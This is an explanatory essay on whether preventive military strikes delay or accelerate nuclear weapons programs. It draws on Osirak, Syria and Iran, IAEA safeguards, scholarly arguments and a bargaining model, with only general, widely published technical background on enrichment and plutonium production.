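# Whether preventive strikes delay or accelerate the weapons programs they target

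## What a preventive strike is and how its effect on a weapons program is measured

A preventive strike is an attack that aims to stop a threat that may arise later. Since 1942, states have repeatedly bombed and sabotaged nuclear facilities to keep rivals from getting nuclear weapons. Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began further air strikes on the country in February 2026. Supporters argue that such attacks delay weapons programs, while critics argue that a government that loses a reactor or an enrichment plant may want the bomb more, expand its program and hide it better.

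Both sides most often cite the raid of June 7, 1981, when eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France and had not yet started up. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, wrote in *Taking Apart Iraq's Nuclear Threat* (2002) that the raid "delayed an Iraqi bomb by at least 15 years." In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), the political scientist Dan Reiter found no substantial delay, because the reactor was a poor source of bomb material and inspectors would probably have caught any misuse of it. He thought the raid may even have sped Iraq up, because Saddam Hussein then put far more into a secret program. Barak and Reiter disagree about what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor, which evidence of the physical damage cannot settle.

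### Prevention and preemption

A preemptive strike aims to forestall an enemy attack that the attacker believes is imminent. Patrick Sullivan, of West Point's Modern War Institute, draws on the work of the political scientist Scott Silverstone to argue that preemption does a state far less political harm abroad than a preventive strike, because other governments accept it as self-defense and a last resort. Other governments can see that a state striking preventively still has time to try something else.

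Israel defended its 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor as self-defense. It did have a reason to strike before the reactor started up, since bombing it later might have caused a meltdown. But that deadline came from the reactor's construction schedule rather than an imminent nuclear attack, as Iraq had no nuclear weapon.

Sullivan doubts that a nuclear program reaches a moment of imminent threat that a state could wait for before striking. If the attacker waits for a test explosion, a failed strike may bring nuclear retaliation. If it waits until the rival is weeks away from a bomb, it needs near-perfect intelligence, which it will rarely have. It therefore has reason to strike early, and a state that errs far enough on the early side can justify bombing a peaceful energy program.

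Not everyone uses "preventive" and "preemptive" the same way. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), uses them to distinguish attacks on early programs from attacks on advanced ones, and officials often call any strike they approve of preemptive. Under the definitions given here, an attack on a state that has no nuclear weapon is almost always preventive, even if its program is advanced.

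### How a state makes a bomb

The explosive core of a nuclear weapon consists of fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. States get it by two routes.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, from about 0.7% in natural uranium. Engineers convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges to separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants link many of them into cascades. Iran's cascades had about 160 to 180 centrifuges each. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. The same centrifuges can make both. The last steps of enrichment are the shortest, so a state that holds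 uranium at 60% has already done most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the radioactive fuel, or in uranium targets that operators have placed in or around the core. To get plutonium for a bomb, the state must reprocess this material, which means dissolving it and separating the plutonium chemically. Workers do this by remote control in shielded rooms called hot cells.

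The routes also give an attacker different targets. A reactor is a single, costly building that takes years to replace. Centrifuges are small, and a state that can manufacture them can install them in several places, including underground.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made. It sets this amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading these figures as minimums. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium.

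Besides obtaining fissile material, a state must weaponize it, which means turning it into a working bomb that can be delivered. In an implosion weapon, a shell of high explosive squeezes the core until it can sustain a chain reaction. Engineers have to shape the explosive charges so that they compress the core evenly, build a device that releases neutrons at the right instant, cast and machine the metal core, and make the whole weapon small enough for an aircraft or missile. As Reiter points out, a state faces these problems however it obtained its fissile material, and a strike on a reactor makes them neither easier nor harder to solve.

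### What inspectors can and cannot see

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires all but five of its members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. The five are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the Arms Control Association notes that they have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection. Iraq and Iran both joined the treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

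Safeguards are the inspections, cameras and accounting by which the IAEA checks that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The state declares its material and facilities. Inspectors compare its reports with the operators' records, check the stocks, take environmental samples, and install seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. They aim to visit often enough that a state cannot divert a significant quantity of material between inspections. Moore estimates that if the agency halved the significant quantity for plutonium, it would need about twice as many inspections.

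IAEA safeguards are strongest where a state has declared what it owns, but even there a government may try to cheat. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the example of an operator who slips undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor, irradiates it to produce plutonium, and then removes it. One of the main disputes about the 1981 raid on Osirak is whether Iraq could have done this there unnoticed.

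Sites that the state never declared are much harder to monitor. In 1997, after undeclared nuclear activities were discovered in several states already under full safeguards, the agency's board approved a Model Additional Protocol. In states that accept it, inspectors may visit a wider range of sites. The IAEA says they usually give 24 hours' notice, and sometimes two hours'. The agency still offers only "credible" assurance and says that absolute assurance is impossible. Safeguards track nuclear material, so inspectors are less likely to notice weapon design work that uses none, such as tests with conventional explosives. Inspectors who find a diversion can report it, but stopping it is up to governments.

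### Delay is a comparison

The delay a strike causes is the difference between the date a state gets a weapon after the strike and the date it would have got one without the strike. The second date is counterfactual, so nobody can observe it.

Suppose a state tests a bomb ten years after an attack. We can't tell from this alone whether the attack delayed the bomb, because that depends on how long the state would otherwise have taken. If it would have taken four years, the attack delayed the bomb by six, and if it would have taken twelve, the attack brought the bomb forward by two.

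The effect is even harder to measure in Iraq, because the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the program before it produced a weapon, so there is no actual completion date either. Barak's figure of fifteen years and Reiter's conclusion of little or no delay therefore each rest on a comparison of two estimates. Both are consistent with Iraq having no bomb in 1991.

Officials' estimates soon after an attack also cause confusion because they often use the same name for different measures, such as the time needed to rebuild a facility and the time needed to regain a path to a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* recounts that after the American strikes of June 2025, a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency report put the setback to Iran's program at "maybe a few months," while Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said that Iran would need "years"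 to rebuild its three main sites. The disagreement was partly about facts, including how many centrifuges had survived. But both statements could be true, since a state might take years to restore three large plants and only months to regain a path to a bomb with machines it had kept elsewhere. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* (Cancian and Park 2025) attributes much of the public argument to commentators using the answer to one question to answer another. In *Iran's Nuclear Reconstitution Options* (2025), Richard Nephew, a former US envoy on Iran, judged that Iran could probably make a few crude bombs without significantly rebuilding its program.

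Other estimates measure breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, leaving out weaponization. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep breakout time at a year or more. It fell after the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran expanded its enrichment, and by May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week." The Congressional Research Service cautions that the old one-year estimate assumed Iran would use its declared plants, although American officials thought it more likely to use secret ones. Diplomats liked breakout time because it gave them a number to negotiate over, but it never fully measured how close Iran was to a bomb.

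Delay is measured by the time to a usable weapon, which depends on what counts as usable. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* (2025) reports that before the June 2025 attacks, American intelligence expected Iran to need one to two weeks for the uranium and at least three months for a deliverable weapon, while Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could have a crude device in 15 days. American officials had estimated that weaponization alone would take anywhere from "several months" to about a year.

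A state can enrich uranium and work on the weapon's design in parallel, so the total time to a bomb can be shorter than the sum of these times. In 2015, American analysts assumed that producing the material and weaponization would each take a year, but that both together would also take about a year. A strike on the quicker task may therefore not delay the bomb. If weaponization takes twelve months and enrichment takes one week, an attack that stretches enrichment to three months does not delay the first bomb when the two tasks run in parallel. The attack adds to the total time only if the state waits for its uranium before it starts on the weapon.

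### A break-even point for extra effort

Losing facilities delays a bomb, but a state can offset the delay by putting more effort into its program. The following arithmetic, which is not taken from the works cited, illustrates how much extra effort cancels a given amount of damage.

Suppose a program has *R* years of work left at its present pace. A strike destroys *L* years' worth of work, and afterwards the program runs at *m* times the old pace. Finishing the weapon then takes (*R* + *L*)/*m* years instead of *R*. The strike delays the weapon only if (*R* + *L*)/*m* is larger than *R*, or equivalently if *m* is smaller than 1 + *L*/*R*.

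With five years of work left and three destroyed, the threshold is 1.6:

| Pace after the strike (*m*) | Years from strike to weapon | Compared with no strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 5 years later |
| 1 | 8 | 3 years later |
| 1.2 | about 6.7 | about 1.7 years later |
| 1.6 | 5 | no change |
| 2 | 4 | 1 year earlier |

A strike can slow the work that follows it, as in the top row. Cancian and Park expected fear of assassination and distrust of colleagues to hamper Iran's recruitment of scientists. The pace *m* refers to progress, and a government that doubles its budget will not usually double its progress.

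Barak claims, in effect, that *L* was large and that Iraq's later efforts did not make up for it. Reiter's view implies that *L* was close to zero, because the reactor was not going to lead to a bomb anyway. When *L* is zero, the threshold is 1, so any increase in the pace of work brings the weapon sooner.

For a given amount of damage, the threshold is higher when a program is nearer its goal. To make up for three years of damage, a program with one year left would have to work four times as fast, while one with ten years left would have to work only 1.3 times as fast. But *L* and *m* also change with the stage of the program, so it doesn't follow that attackers should strike late. Braut-Hegghammer argues that a state with advanced technology can rebuild faster, while one with a rudimentary program may find the cost of starting again unacceptable.

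### When the state has not decided

The formula assumes that a state is trying to build a bomb, but many programs do not fit that assumption. A government may develop the means to make nuclear weapons without deciding whether to make them, a strategy scholars call hedging. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes Iran's program as probably, in part, a case of hedging. In 2025 American intelligence stated publicly that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003.

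Such a state has no *R*. One can estimate how long it would need to build a bomb if it chose to, but there is no expected completion date for a strike to postpone. A strike instead changes the probability that the state will decide to build, and could raise or lower it. Braut-Hegghammer thought in 2011 that an attack could speed acquisition by a state like Iran, which could produce fissile material but whose leaders had not agreed to build a weapon. Cancian and Park stress the other possibility, that a government with a struggling economy may not want to spend billions on rebuilding.

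A strike can therefore delay a program technically while its political effect makes the government more likely to build a bomb. For example, again with invented numbers, a government might have a one-in-five chance of deciding to build a bomb in the coming decade and need one year to do it. A strike raises the time needed to three years but also doubles the chance of that decision to two in five.

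## Three views of what strikes do to weapons programs

Some people think that strikes delay weapons programs, and others think that strikes accelerate them. Some scholars take a third view, that the result depends on the target, and above all on how far its program had advanced.

### Strikes buy time

Israel has turned the buying-time view into a standing policy. Two days after the Osirak raid, Prime Minister Menachem Begin told a press conference that Saddam Hussein would have had several bombs within about four years. The following week he told an American television program that every future Israeli prime minister would act the same way in similar circumstances, a policy that became known as the Begin Doctrine. Israel followed it when it bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025)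 traces the June 2025 attack on Iran to the same logic. The article criticizes the doctrine but accepts that both earlier raids set back young programs.

Begin believed that a handful of Iraqi bombs could destroy Israel. On that view, a strike can be worthwhile even if it only delays a program, because it keeps the country safe for as long as the enemy has no bomb.

A strike delays a program most plainly by forcing the target to replace what it lost. Michael Eisenstadt (2025), in *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program*, a paper for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, estimates that replacing a plutonium-producing reactor, or switching to enrichment, could take at least five to seven years. The replacement may also be worse. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the 1981 raid may have increased the long-term danger from Iraq, but finds that it forced Iraq onto a harder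 and slower technical route. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter calls the best argued, thinks this change of route was decisive. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, and by 1991 it had not solved the supply, scientific and engineering problems of enrichment.

Foreign suppliers may also pull out after a strike. France did not rebuild Osirak. Tamsett argues that the raid also drew attention to Iraq's ambitions, making sensitive equipment harder to buy. Reiter finds this puzzling, since the raid revealed nothing new about those ambitions and Iraq kept buying equipment abroad. Losing suppliers should matter most to a state that cannot build reactors or centrifuges itself.

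### Time for something else to happen

The best-known argument that a delay of a few years can make a strike worthwhile comes from Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council. In his 2004 book *The Persian Puzzle*, Pollack accepted that the Osirak raid only set Iraq back, but argued that it left Saddam without a bomb during the Iran-Iraq War and the Gulf War of 1991. In the passage Reiter quotes, Pollack wrote that this was "just enough of a delay to prevent him from ever acquiring one." If Pollack is right, the raid only had to delay the program until something else ended it, as United Nations inspectors did when they dismantled what remained after the 1991 war.

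Eisenstadt extends the argument to Syria, where civil war broke out four years after the Israeli raid and brought down the Assad government in 2024. The case for delay is that it gives unforeseen events like these more time to occur.

A delay can make a bomb less likely even if the target eventually replaces everything it lost. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of an event that ends the program for good, such as a war, a revolution or an agreement. A program that needs ten years then has about a 60% chance of producing a bomb, and one that needs fifteen has about a 46% chance, so a five-year delay cuts the chance by more than a fifth. The benefit is smaller if the strike makes such an event less likely, for instance by wrecking negotiations, and larger if the strike weakens the government.

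Pollack's argument holds only if Iraq would have had a bomb by 1991 without the Israeli strike. Reiter denies that it would have, because Iraqi scientists had still not solved the problems of weapon design by then. Supporters of the raid disagree widely about how much time it gained. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, cites a figure of three to four years, compared with Barak's fifteen. It adds that neither Iraq nor Syria ever successfully restarted its program. Iraq never successfully restarted its reactor program, but it kept pursuing a bomb by other means.

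According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Pollack treated a U.S. air campaign against Iran as a last option, to be considered only as part of a wider policy of containment. He expected diplomacy and sanctions to be enough, the magazine reported.

### Striking again

Iraq and Syria each depended on a single reactor, which one raid could destroy. Iran had more than half a dozen main sites, some deep underground. Three months before the attacks of June 2025, Eisenstadt expected some of Iran's capability to survive any bombing. A small secret enrichment plant might need only a few hundred advanced centrifuges. If Iran moved quickly, it could restore a significant enrichment capability within a year or two, and sooner if it had kept machines and enriched uranium out of the attackers' reach.

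Eisenstadt also draws on the record of bombed industries. After the Second World War, the US Strategic Bombing Survey found that even direct hits on vital processes did not put German ball bearing plants out of operation, because workers adapted general-purpose machines from other parts of the factory. Oil plants that bombers had completely shut down were producing again within weeks. Centrifuges are more delicate than machine tools, so Iran's losses might be harder to repair. But a bomb takes little material, and Iran held about twenty bombs' worth of enriched uranium in early 2025. Eisenstadt calculated that even if attackers matched the unusually high success rates of Israel's 2024 strikes on missile stocks and factories, enough might survive for two or three bombs.

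Eisenstadt therefore treats a preventive attack as the start of a campaign that could last for years. Intelligence agencies watch for rebuilding, saboteurs disrupt it, and aircraft return when sabotage is no longer enough. He calls this "mowing the grass." Sabotage causes less diplomatic trouble than bombing, but he thinks Israel's sabotage of Iran had reached diminishing returns by 2021 because Israel was reluctant to back it with force.

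The prospect of further strikes might also deter rebuilding. In Eisenstadt's account, Iran's leaders would ask whether they could resume weapons research without getting caught, whether getting caught would lead to an attack, and whether that attack might hit the armed forces, the economy and the leadership as well. The same prospect could instead lead them to rush to build a bomb before the next attack.

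By the arithmetic of the previous section, if each strike destroys *L* years' worth of work and the program runs at *m* times its old pace between strikes, the attacker can hold it in place by striking every *L*/*m* years. If each strike destroys two years' worth and the program runs at 1.5 times its old pace, the attacker must strike every 16 months. If the target hides its work better and each strike destroys only one year's worth, the interval falls to 8 months. The policy fails if the target can finish a bomb between strikes.

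Critics expect strikes to make states hide their programs better. Reiter notes that Iraq, Iran and North Korea dispersed and concealed their facilities after 1981. In her Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer doubted that repeated strikes could be a lasting solution and saw more promise in negotiation. Iran, Iraq and Libya had each at some point offered to give up nuclear capabilities in exchange for better relations with the United States, and strikes can make such a deal harder to reach.

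Eisenstadt takes no position on the use of force. He warns that a strike could lead Iran to stop hedging and redouble its efforts, and that a failed first attack would make later ones harder to justify. He also thinks the most important question is how to use the time gained. The attackers might seek a better agreement than they could get before the strike, persuade Iran to keep a smaller program, or strengthen the defenses of its neighbors.

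### Strikes backfire

*The Osirak Fallacy* (Betts 2006) challenged those who cited the 1981 raid as a model for dealing with Iran. Betts saw no evidence that the raid had delayed Iraq's weapons program and thought the raid might have accelerated it. Iraq had made no move to build the reprocessing plant it would have needed to get plutonium from the reactor in quantity, and it could pursue enrichment without a reactor. Nine years after the raid, Iraq was very close to a weapon, and Betts wrote that Saddam might have had one if he had waited another year before invading Kuwait. On that reading, what Pollack calls just enough of a delay owed a great deal to the bad timing of Saddam's invasion.

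One view is that a strike can speed up a program by convincing the target's leaders that they need nuclear weapons. Before the attack, they may be unsure. The attack shows them that a stronger enemy is willing to bomb their country and that NPT membership will not prevent it, while a nuclear deterrent might. Reiter thinks Saddam's commitment grew for this reason.

A strike can also bring the program more money and attention. Nuclear scientists compete for these with the armed forces and other ministries, and a leader who has just lost a reactor to enemy bombers has a strong reason to favor the scientists. Iraq's program grew many times over after the 1981 strike on its reactor.

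The new work then proceeds in secret, because a government that has lost a declared site to bombing has reason to hide the next one. Reiter adds that the ruins helped Iraq pretend that its nuclear projects had ended with the reactor.

Outsiders may believe this, and Braut-Hegghammer warned that attacks can create "a false sense of security." Betts points to the much larger bombing campaign of 1991. The coalition destroyed the nuclear installations it knew about in Iraq, but after the war UN inspectors found a huge weapons infrastructure completely unknown to Western intelligence. Without inspections on the ground, the coalition could easily have believed that the bombing had destroyed the whole program.

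Sullivan adopts Silverstone's distinction between preventive and preemptive attacks. Silverstone calls the general pattern, in which a military operation achieves its military objective but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run, the preventive war paradox. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* treats Osirak as an example. Damage to the attacker's standing abroad can also make alliances harder to form.

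Defenders of strikes can reply that wanting a bomb more does not make a state better at building one. Secrecy also hinders a program, because it cannot openly buy a reactor or hire foreign engineers. Iraq still had no bomb a decade after the raid, and Braut-Hegghammer describes gross inefficiencies in its program. Tamsett goes further and treats the lack of an Iraqi bomb in 1991 as proof that the raid worked. That ignores what would have happened without the raid, but Iraq's experience shows that a determined government with plenty of money can work for years without getting a bomb.

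Another reply is that the target might have gone ahead anyway. In 1975 Saddam publicly called buying the French reactors the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Reiter himself reports that in December 1979, a year and a half before the raid, Saddam ordered his scientists to build one. His source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose reliability others have disputed. If the order was real, the raid cannot have created Saddam's ambition, though it may have strengthened it.

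Reiter replies that good inspections at Osirak might eventually have driven Iraq to a secret program, but probably only after some years, once inspectors had thwarted its attempts to produce plutonium at the reactor. The raid ended those attempts early, so it may have saved Iraq more time if Osirak was a poor route to the bomb than if it was a good one.

### The result depends on the target

In the Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer hypothesizes that the effect of an attack varies with how much of the nuclear fuel cycle the target has mastered. The fuel cycle is the series of steps that turn uranium ore into reactor fuel and, in some countries, separate plutonium from that fuel. She suggests that the probable outcomes resemble a bell curve.

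Some states have minimal nuclear infrastructure, perhaps a research reactor bought abroad. An attack may lead them to give up their weapons programs, because of the cost of rebuilding or because suppliers will no longer sell them sensitive technology.

After a strike, some states that are moving toward a complete fuel cycle will drop their weapons effort and others will intensify it. The attack makes a weapon more expensive, and leaders may fear another attack or find that their security concerns have changed. But the attack also gives them a reason to want a deterrent, and they have enough technology left to pursue one.

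States that have mastered the whole nuclear fuel cycle, such as Iran, are at the other end. They can rebuild faster, they have already spent a great deal, and influential people at home have a stake in restoring what was lost. An attack may therefore speed up their programs.

Braut-Hegghammer describes a danger of backfire that rises as the program advances, with the most mixed results in the middle. The name "bell curve" is slightly misleading because it suggests that the danger rises and then falls.

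She offered it as a plausible hypothesis, and in 2011 there were few cases to test it on. By her count, there had arguably been only three attacks aimed narrowly at nuclear infrastructure, in Norway, Iraq and Syria, and none of the targets was close to producing a bomb. Her prediction about advanced programs, which mattered most for policy toward Iran, therefore rested mainly on reasoning.

Iraq is hard to fit to the hypothesis. In 1981 it had an unfinished reactor that it could not have built alone, which seems to put it near the end of the curve where states give up. Yet in *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer finds that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. One could move Iraq to the middle of the curve, but the hypothesis predicts nothing if states are placed only after their reactions are known. She allows that a target's security environment also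 matters, and Iraq was at war with Iran when Israel struck. The more such circumstances determine the outcome, the less the program's stage alone can predict it.

The stage of a program also affects whether anyone attacks it. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*, when a state is close to having a bomb, its enemies may hold back for fear that it will quickly build one, or they may attack before it can.

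### When an attacker chooses to strike

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe built a mathematical model of that decision in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). Two states, A and B, bargain over a set of disputed issues. A is the potential attacker. B has no nuclear weapons and would get better terms if it had them. After the opening round, each round, which one can think of as a year, runs as follows:

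1. A may receive intelligence about B's program.
2. A either attacks or offers B a division of the disputed issues.
3. B accepts the offer, or rejects it and goes to war.
4. If there is peace, B decides whether to work on the bomb.
5. Chance determines whether the work makes progress.

B has to pass through two stages to get a bomb. Each year A has some chance of learning which stage B is in, and otherwise it learns nothing. A finds out immediately if B succeeds.

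Bas and Coe solve the model by working backward. Once B has a bomb, A offers better terms and B accepts them, so there is no war. Until then, B always works on the bomb unless the two sides have made a nonproliferation deal, because in the model B loses nothing if an attempt fails and gets better terms if it succeeds.

A has a harder choice. War is costly, but in the model it settles the dispute and ends B's program for good. If A tolerates the program, it avoids the cost of war and can hold B to poor terms for the time being, but it will have to concede more once B has a bomb. Suppose that A knows B is one step away. In simplified notation, the condition that Bas and Coe derive for an attack is:

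*p* − *a* + [*ds*/(1 − *d*)] × (*p* − *q* − *a* − *b*) > 1

Here *p* is A's chance of winning a war now, and *q* is its chance once B has a bomb. War inflicts yearly losses of *a* on A and *b* on B, measured as shares of the disputed issues. A values next year's gains at *d* times this year's, and *s* is the chance that B finishes the bomb in a given year. The 1 on the right stands for everything in dispute, which is the most A could take in a year of peace.

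Since *p* − *a* is always less than 1, A attacks only if the power it stands to lose, *p* − *q*, is greater than the combined costs of war. B must also be likely enough to get the bomb soon. With invented values of 0.8 for *p*, 0.65 for *q*, 0.04 for each side's costs and 0.95 for *d*, A attacks if B's chance of finishing the bomb each year is above about 18%. It would therefore attack at 25% and tolerate the program at 10%.

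A usually does not know how far B has got, and it grows more suspicious the longer it goes without news. Suppose B has a 30% chance each year of passing the first stage and then a 25% chance each year of finishing the bomb. If A once knew that B was in the first stage and has heard nothing since, it should put the chance that B has reached the second stage at about 24% after one year, 51% after three and 65% after five. The chance would rise faster if A did not know that B still has no bomb, which is some evidence that B is still in the first stage.

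If A would attack a program it knew was in the second stage, it watches and waits. It strikes when it learns that B has reached that stage, or when it has gone too long without news. An attack made without news may be a mistake, because B may still be in the first stage. B may also get lucky and finish before A is worried enough to act. If the second stage is easier to pass than the first, A's suspicion that B has reached it levels off short of certainty, and A may never attack without definite intelligence.

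The model's most surprising result is that policies meant to delay a program can encourage proliferation. In the example where A attacks, B has a 25% chance each year of finishing the second stage. If export controls or sabotage cut that chance to 10%, the expected time to finish rises from four years to ten, but A no longer finds the program worth a war. Since nothing else in the model stops B, B eventually gets the bomb.

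Better monitoring can have a similar effect. Each report that B is still at an early stage gives A a reason to wait, and B may advance before the next report. The Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the article, attributes this to complacency. In the model, though, A is responding rationally to a lower risk, even if waiting sometimes turns out badly. If A would wait just as long as before, however, slowing the program makes B less likely to finish first.

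Bas and Coe compared the model with a dataset of 219 cases. According to the Chicago Policy Review, the likelihood of an attack in peacetime was about 6% when estimates put the bomb less than four years away, and 1.9% when they put it further off. Potential attackers were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the nearer cases. They seem to respond to how close a program looks to getting the bomb, but they did not attack most of the programs that seemed near.

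The model mainly supports the view that results depend on the target, because B's stage and speed determine whether A attacks or tolerates the program. It also somewhat supports the worry about false confidence, since a state that sees a rival's program slow down may wait too long. It does not test the central claim of Betts and Reiter. In the model, B always wants the bomb, so an attack cannot make it more determined, and war ends the program, so B never rebuilds. The model still suggests a risk in striking to buy time, because the state that gains the time may become less willing to act later.

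If states attack programs that seem close to producing a bomb, comparing attacked programs with those left alone will be misleading. The attacked programs were already closer to success, so their rapid progress after a strike might have happened anyway.

In a related paper, Bas and Coe consider when the two sides can make a deal instead. They argue that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would occur without one, so a credible threat to strike may be useful even if nobody carries it out. Deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and continue its program. If this is right, a strike that sets an advanced program back to an intermediate stage could make an agreement harder to reach.

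### Where the views part

The three views give different answers to these questions:

- Would the destroyed facility have led to a bomb?
- Did the attack cause the effort that followed, or had the government already decided to build a bomb?
- How much progress did the extra effort produce? Budgets and staff numbers are easier to find than evidence of solved technical problems.
- Did the program become harder for inspectors and intelligence agencies to see, and did outsiders realize it?
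- Did anything end the program during the time gained? If so, would it have happened without the strike?
- Can the attacker keep finding and hitting what the target rebuilds, and for how many years?
- Do advanced programs react differently from young ones in states with similar wealth and similar enemies?

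## What Iraq's Osirak reactor could have produced had it survived

Israel bombed Osirak after other attempts to stop the reactor had failed. Its diplomats could not talk France out of the sale. In April 1979 saboteurs, whom Reiter identifies as Israeli agents, damaged the reactor's core while it was still in France. Iranian aircraft hit the site in September 1980 but did little damage. That autumn, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*, Israeli military intelligence reported that the reactor would start up between July and November 1981.

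Begin wanted to strike before then, and raised the question with his security cabinet in October 1980. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* describes an intense debate. The deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, among others, doubted the case for a raid. Saguy thought Iraq would need five to ten years to produce the material for a bomb. Begin relied on a worst-case estimate of one to two years for a weapon.

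On the day of the raid, the F-16s and an escort of F-15s flew low over Jordan and Saudi Arabia. In less than two minutes, they destroyed the larger of the site's two French reactors, which could have made plutonium. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. The smaller reactor survived, and in November inspectors found that Iraq still had all the fuel France had delivered, about 12.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, or half a significant quantity. Most of it was in the smaller reactor's pool.

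### The reactor Iraq wanted and the one it bought

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which Reiter says would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a copy of Osiris, a French research reactor for testing how materials withstand radiation, along with a small companion reactor. The larger reactor had a nominal output of 70 megawatts of heat, though Reiter notes that an attached heavy water device would have limited it to 40.

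How much plutonium a reactor makes depends on its spare neutrons. Each fission of uranium-235 releases about 2.4 neutrons, one of which must cause the next fission. The rest can make plutonium, but many escape or get absorbed by other materials. Graphite absorbs few neutrons, so a graphite reactor can run on natural uranium, and plutonium builds up inside that fuel.

Osirak's core sat in a pool of ordinary water, which absorbs more neutrons. Its fuel was 93% uranium-235, so it contained very little uranium-238 that could become plutonium. Hans Gruemm, in *Safeguards and Tamuz*, an article he wrote as head of the IAEA's safeguards department, called the amount that would accumulate in the fuel negligible. (Tamuz, or Tammuz, was Iraq's name for the reactors.)

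Iraq would have had to put extra uranium into the reactor to produce a useful amount of plutonium. In the most productive arrangement, according to Gruemm, operators would remove the reflectors, which send escaping neutrons back into the core, and place 15 to 20 elements of natural or depleted uranium among the fuel. They would also surround the core with a blanket of more uranium.

### How much plutonium it could have made

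Estimates of the reactor's yearly output range from 1 to 25 kilograms. The Congressional Research Service put the plutonium needed for a sophisticated bomb at 5 kilograms and for a simpler one at 15. The table shows how long the reactor would have taken to make each amount at the rates Reiter reports:

| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg | Time to make 15 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years | 15 years |
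| Iraqi | 2 kg | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| French | 4 kg | 15 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Israeli | 8 kg | 7.5 months | about 23 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | about 2.5 months | about 7 months |

These times assume that Iraq evaded the inspectors throughout and lost no plutonium in reprocessing.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how Iraq would have run the reactor. The CIA's estimate of 1 kilogram of plutonium assumed no uranium blanket around the core. The agency thought a blanket could raise output to 10 kilograms, but it strongly doubted that Iraq could build one unnoticed.

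Reiter also cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that Iraq would have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. The original paper, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), gives that range only for a reactor doing ordinary research. It assumes that the reactor would make about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year and that a first bomb would require 10 to 30 kilograms, because workshops need more plutonium than ends up in the weapon. The paper estimates that if Iraq had run the reactor solely for plutonium, it would more likely have made 6 to 10 kilograms a year and might in theory have had a sophisticated bomb within two years. It describes the conditions for this as unlikely to be met. The State Department calculated a similar upper range of 5 to 10 kilograms a year.

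A rough calculation supports these figures. Producing a megawatt of heat for a day uses up about a gram of uranium-235. At 40 megawatts for 300 days a year, Osirak would have fissioned about 12.6 kilograms. Another Congressional Research Service paper in the same volume assumes one spare neutron for every two fissions, which gives about half a kilogram of plutonium for each kilogram of uranium fissioned. Osirak would then have made about 6 kilograms a year, or about 11 at its nominal power. Tamsett's figure looks far too high. Making 25 kilograms a year at 40 megawatts, even without shutdowns, would take about 1.6 spare neutrons per fission, and a fission leaves at most 1.4.

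Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium compared with the reactor Iraq had wanted. It could still have made enough for one or perhaps two bombs a year if Iraq had rebuilt the core for that purpose, run the reactor almost continuously and kept receiving fuel.

### What Iraq would have had to hide

French technicians were at the site continuously and filed daily reports. Under the sale agreement, French staff were to manage the reactor through 1989. IAEA inspectors would also have visited, and the agency planned to install cameras.

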